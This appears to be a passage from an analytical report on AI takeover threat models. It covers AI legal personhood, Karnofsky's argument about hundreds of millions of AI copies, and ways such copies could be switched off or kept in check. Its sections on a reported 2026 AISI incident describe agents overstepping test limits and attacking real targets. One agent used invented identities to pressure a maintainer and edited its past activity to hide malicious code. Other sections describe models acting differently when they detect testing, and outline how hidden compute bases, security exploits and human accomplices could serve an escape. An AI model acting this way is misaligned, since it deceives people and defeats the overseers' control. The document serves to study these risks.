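Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to AI systems' rights. The law could forbid AI systems that own property from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power. Courts could fine these systems because they would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein want penalties based on how much a violation would help the system escape control, even if it has done no harm yet.

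Fining a copy may achieve little if it is willing to sacrifice itself for the other copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could share legal responsibility, and that penalties might have to apply to the whole group or its creator.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving AI systems rights would reduce risk overall, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights will almost certainly attack. But if developers can build capable systems that don't want to attack, granting them rights gives up some control for a smaller benefit. Peaceful trade could also leave people with a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on what AI systems can own as a possible remedy.

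Other proposals differ mainly in how much control they leave to people:

- *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) examines corporate-style personhood, under which society chooses which rights and duties to grant. That could allow a cap on what an AI system owns.
- *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers a right to continued existence for AI persons, which a government could override for a compelling reason such as human safety.
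- *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the compute they need to exist.

The last proposal would work badly when AI systems are cheap to copy. If every copy had a right to its own compute, anyone who made a million copies would create a million claims on hardware.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that it had cleared a Senate committee by 20 April. The bill's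 sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

Supporters of the laws have religious motives, want to keep people accountable for harm and hope to protect children. Critics think the laws come too early. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that legislators can't settle whether AI is conscious. It leaves open whether AI systems should have personhood, because personhood might encourage them to behave safely or might help them accumulate power.

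The lopsided votes offer some support for Jedlička's view that societies react before a technology arrives. But these laws were easy to pass because they faced almost no organised opposition and no company had to give up a profitable product. A law limiting how many workers a company could replace would be a much harder test of his view.

Denying AI systems legal personhood prevents them from owning companies in their own names, but a company with human shareholders could still let AI make all its decisions, and a government could still replace its officials with copies of an AI system. Drago and Laine's argument applies even if AI systems own nothing, because the people who own the AI could stop needing everyone else.

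## Judging whether a population of copies could overpower people

People could lose political influence without any fighting, but AI systems might also use force. In the Cold Takes essay where he estimates 300 million copies, Karnofsky argues that such a population could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity, even if no copy were smarter than a person.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

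Earlier versions of the argument rely on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined an AI system that could hack software across the world, manipulate people and design weapons that beat any army. Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on abilities like these. His own version goes like this:

1. A developer trains a system that can do anything a person can do remotely, and runs hundreds of millions of copies.
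2. The copies have the skills of highly paid people such as scientists, engineers and traders. They earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
3. Companies and governments use the copies everywhere, perhaps including in robots and weapons. The copies mostly behave well, because an isolated attack would fail.
4. Some copies secure an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without anyone switching them off.
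5. Once they have enough weapons, robots or control over other people's computers, they act together and win.

Running only a few copies wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because one escaped copy could then rent or steal unused hardware with little competition. Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Some of these steps look slower than you would expect from the number of copies. Copies of one model would tend to spot the same mispriced shares, so a million traders might earn little more than a thousand would. A new product still needs prototypes, trials and often official approval, and a company with 100 million new workers has to decide what each one should do. These delays don't refute Karnofsky's argument, but they give people more time to notice a problem and other AI systems more time to catch up. Rivals might have similar systems within a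 year or two.

### What copying does and does not supply

Karnofsky's conclusion needs five things to be true at once, and copying guarantees only the first:

| Premise | What copying contributes |
|---|---|
| There are many AI workers | As many as the available compute can run |
| They are skilled | Spreads any skill the model has, but adds no new ones |
| They share a hostile aim | Doesn't create one, but spreads any that training has produced |
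| They coordinate | Makes them alike, which may help |
| They have a secure base | Nothing, though a small base could hold many copies |

Karnofsky explicitly assumes the hostile aim, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" developers keep building systems that work together to overthrow humanity. His essay therefore describes what might happen if copies attacked, but does not estimate how likely an attack is.

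Copying does change how a hostile aim would be distributed. Suppose each newly trained model has a 1% chance of a hidden hostile aim. If the world ran 100 independently trained models, the chance that at least one was hostile would be

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

but there would be almost no chance that most of them were. If everybody ran copies of a single model, there would be a 99% chance that no copy was hostile and a 1% chance that all of them were. Relying on one model makes a lone hostile system less likely and a united hostile population much more likely.

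If each of five equally popular models had a 1% chance of being hostile, and their faults were independent, the chance that at least three were hostile would be about one in 100,000. But developers use similar data and training methods, so the true chance would be higher.

A fault may also appear in only some situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, where misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind. That difference makes sense because copies can help catch a fault that few of them show at any one time, but are poor at catching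 one they all share.

### Harm without a hostile aim

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026. The institute ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

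In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. A faulty prompt had made some agents believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits, but in other runs agents exceeded those limits even though they had everything they needed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the test lacked the safeguards Anthropic applies to models on general release, such as Fable 5.

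Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were only part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, which is evidence against treating the five models in the example as independent.

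An AI agent can therefore do serious harm without wanting to overthrow anyone. But an agent that breaks rules to finish a task has little reason to join a long conspiracy, so the incident supports only part of what Karnofsky assumes.

### Whether copies would side with one another

Two copies of a model have the same trained tendencies but can have opposite goals. If one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller, they will push for different prices. To work together against people, they would need an aim from training strong enough to override both owners' instructions.

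Some agents in the AISI test did cooperate. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. But they were all trying to solve the same problem, so this is better evidence of cooperation on a shared task than of loyalty between copies.

The earlier experiments with teams of agents also had mixed results. Team training made some agents less likely to report problems to people, but agents in another group tried to stop others from cheating.

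Identical copies do have one advantage in building trust, since each can predict what another would do by working out what it would do itself in the same position. But a copy can't see the instructions another has received, and anyone can send it a message while pretending to be a fellow copy. Developers could do this to see which copies agree to join a plot.

This makes recruiting a large conspiracy risky. Suppose each approach to another copy has a 0.1% chance of alerting somebody. The chance of approaching 1,000 copies without being caught is

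0.999^1,000 = 37%

For 10,000 copies, it is about one in 22,000. Copies with the same weights might coordinate without sending messages by all treating the same public event as a signal, but each would have to act without knowing whether the others were ready.

A common objection to Karnofsky is that the AI systems of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. He replies that this balance of power doesn't help if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison is then between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of people.

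The reply follows from his assumption, but the assumption is much harder to justify for all AI systems than for copies of one model. A system that reliably serves its owner would report a plot by a competitor's system. Hostile copies would have to deceive such systems, win them over, or defeat both the systems and their owners. The danger therefore depends partly on how much of the world's compute runs a single model or closely related ones.

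### Switching the copies off

People can switch off the servers that copies run on. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of copies could get around it. They might persuade, threaten or bribe people into renting servers for them, so that their headquarters would officially be human property. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's machines and pretend to still be doing the company's work.

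Developers have begun to let outsiders assess this kind of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

There are security holes that AI copies could exploit. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying published fixes that had not yet reached users. In tests of unauthorised self-copying, AI agents can complete many of the necessary steps, but this doesn't show that their copies could survive for long against people trying to remove them.

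The hardware needed for a hidden headquarters depends on the model. Based on figures for Nvidia's GB300 chips, a million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 17,000 chips and 16 megawatts, not counting cooling. A front company might rent that much without attracting attention. A million sessions of the most capable models would need 11 to 58 times as much hardware and would draw roughly 180 to 950 megawatts. Nobody could hide a site that size, so the copies would have to keep their activity there secret.

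The copies would also need replacement parts. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be left after six and a half years. People still run the factories that make processors and memory, as well as the mines and power stations that supply those factories. Copies that attacked before robots could do this work would cut off their own supplies.

Hostile copies would therefore do better to wait, as Karnofsky expects them to. People's control over the supply chain is a strong protection now, but it would weaken as robots took over more of the work. Even on the optimistic production path described earlier, factories would not have built a billion humanoid robots until 2037.

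Karnofsky's scenario barely covers how governments would behave before 2036. A government that regarded AI as decisive in war would guard its laboratories closely, which would make theft and secret copying harder. It might also give AI systems a fortified site with its own power supply and make them difficult to switch off, so that an enemy could not shut them down. The copies would then have a secure base without having to deceive anyone. A rival government hurrying to catch up might skip safety work.

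### Acting without bodies

Karnofsky answers the objection that AI systems don't have bodies by asking readers to imagine a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They could make money, hire people and operate machines remotely. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out an important weakness of AI systems, which is that people can switch them off.

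In the AISI incident, an agent tried to get people to act for it. Besides pressuring the maintainer, it sent messages and files to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

A larger number of copies could ask more people for help, which would give them more chances to find someone less careful. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, approaching 10,000 people would produce about ten accomplices. It would also leave about 9,990 people who had seen a failed attempt, and any of them could report it.

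### Warning signs and corrections

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. In a revolution, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also predicted that companies would occasionally catch AI systems stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, and that the world would keep using AI.

That prediction has held up so far. Three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that could block such actions as they happened, but companies went on using AI models.

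Shared weights give defenders an advantage that governments don't have against human rebels, since arresting one rebel doesn't change the others. If developers find a flaw in the weights by studying one copy, they can train a corrected version and replace every copy they run. They can also test the same model as often as they like. If a flaw shows up once in 10,000 tries on average, 30,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it.

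But more tests don't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In replays of the July incident, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. So it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Corrections also protect only the copies that receive them. The Firefox attacks worked because fixes had not reached users, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Shared weights also help attackers, since a message that misleads one copy may well mislead millions.

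### How evaluators judged the risk in late 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

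The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They say they did not change any of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Their verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones. Running more copies of a limited model creates more opportunities for harm, but it doesn't remove the model's limits, such as an inability to carry out a long plan in secret. A better model might not have those limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up that research,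 the limits on their abilities may not last long.

### Compute as national strength

A government could use obedient copies to overpower other people, even if the AI had no hostile aims. If copies can do research, run factories and direct weapons, a country's strength may come to depend more on its chips than on its population. Bogaart and colleagues estimate the American share of AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

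China has about 730 million people in work and the United States about 160 million. The table adds each country's share of the world's copies, assuming that those shares stay the same and that a copy can do any worker's job:

| Copies worldwide, in full-time equivalents | American people and copies | Chinese people and copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 million | 730 million |
| 140 million | 260 million | 740 million |
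| 920 million | 820 million | 820 million |
| 3.6 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.1 billion |

If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year from 140 million at the end of 2027, the two countries would be level by early 2029.

The choice of model could change this comparison. On a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, China could run 190 million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the United States used its 72% share of those chips only for the most capable models, it could run 24 to 120 million sessions. But American companies can download and run DeepSeek too. Because model weights are much easier to move across borders than chips, a country's stock of chips is probably a better guide to its long-run strength than the quality of its own models.

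More chips would add to research strength sooner than to military strength, because armies also need drones, ships and ammunition. More copies could improve a weapon's design long before they could increase the number of weapons. China can build robot factories much faster than most Western countries.

Strength that depends on chips would also be easier to destroy. An enemy could disable a large share of a country's copies by attacking a few dozen data centres or the power lines that supply them. A war over Taiwan could then cut off the chips the country needed to replace its losses.
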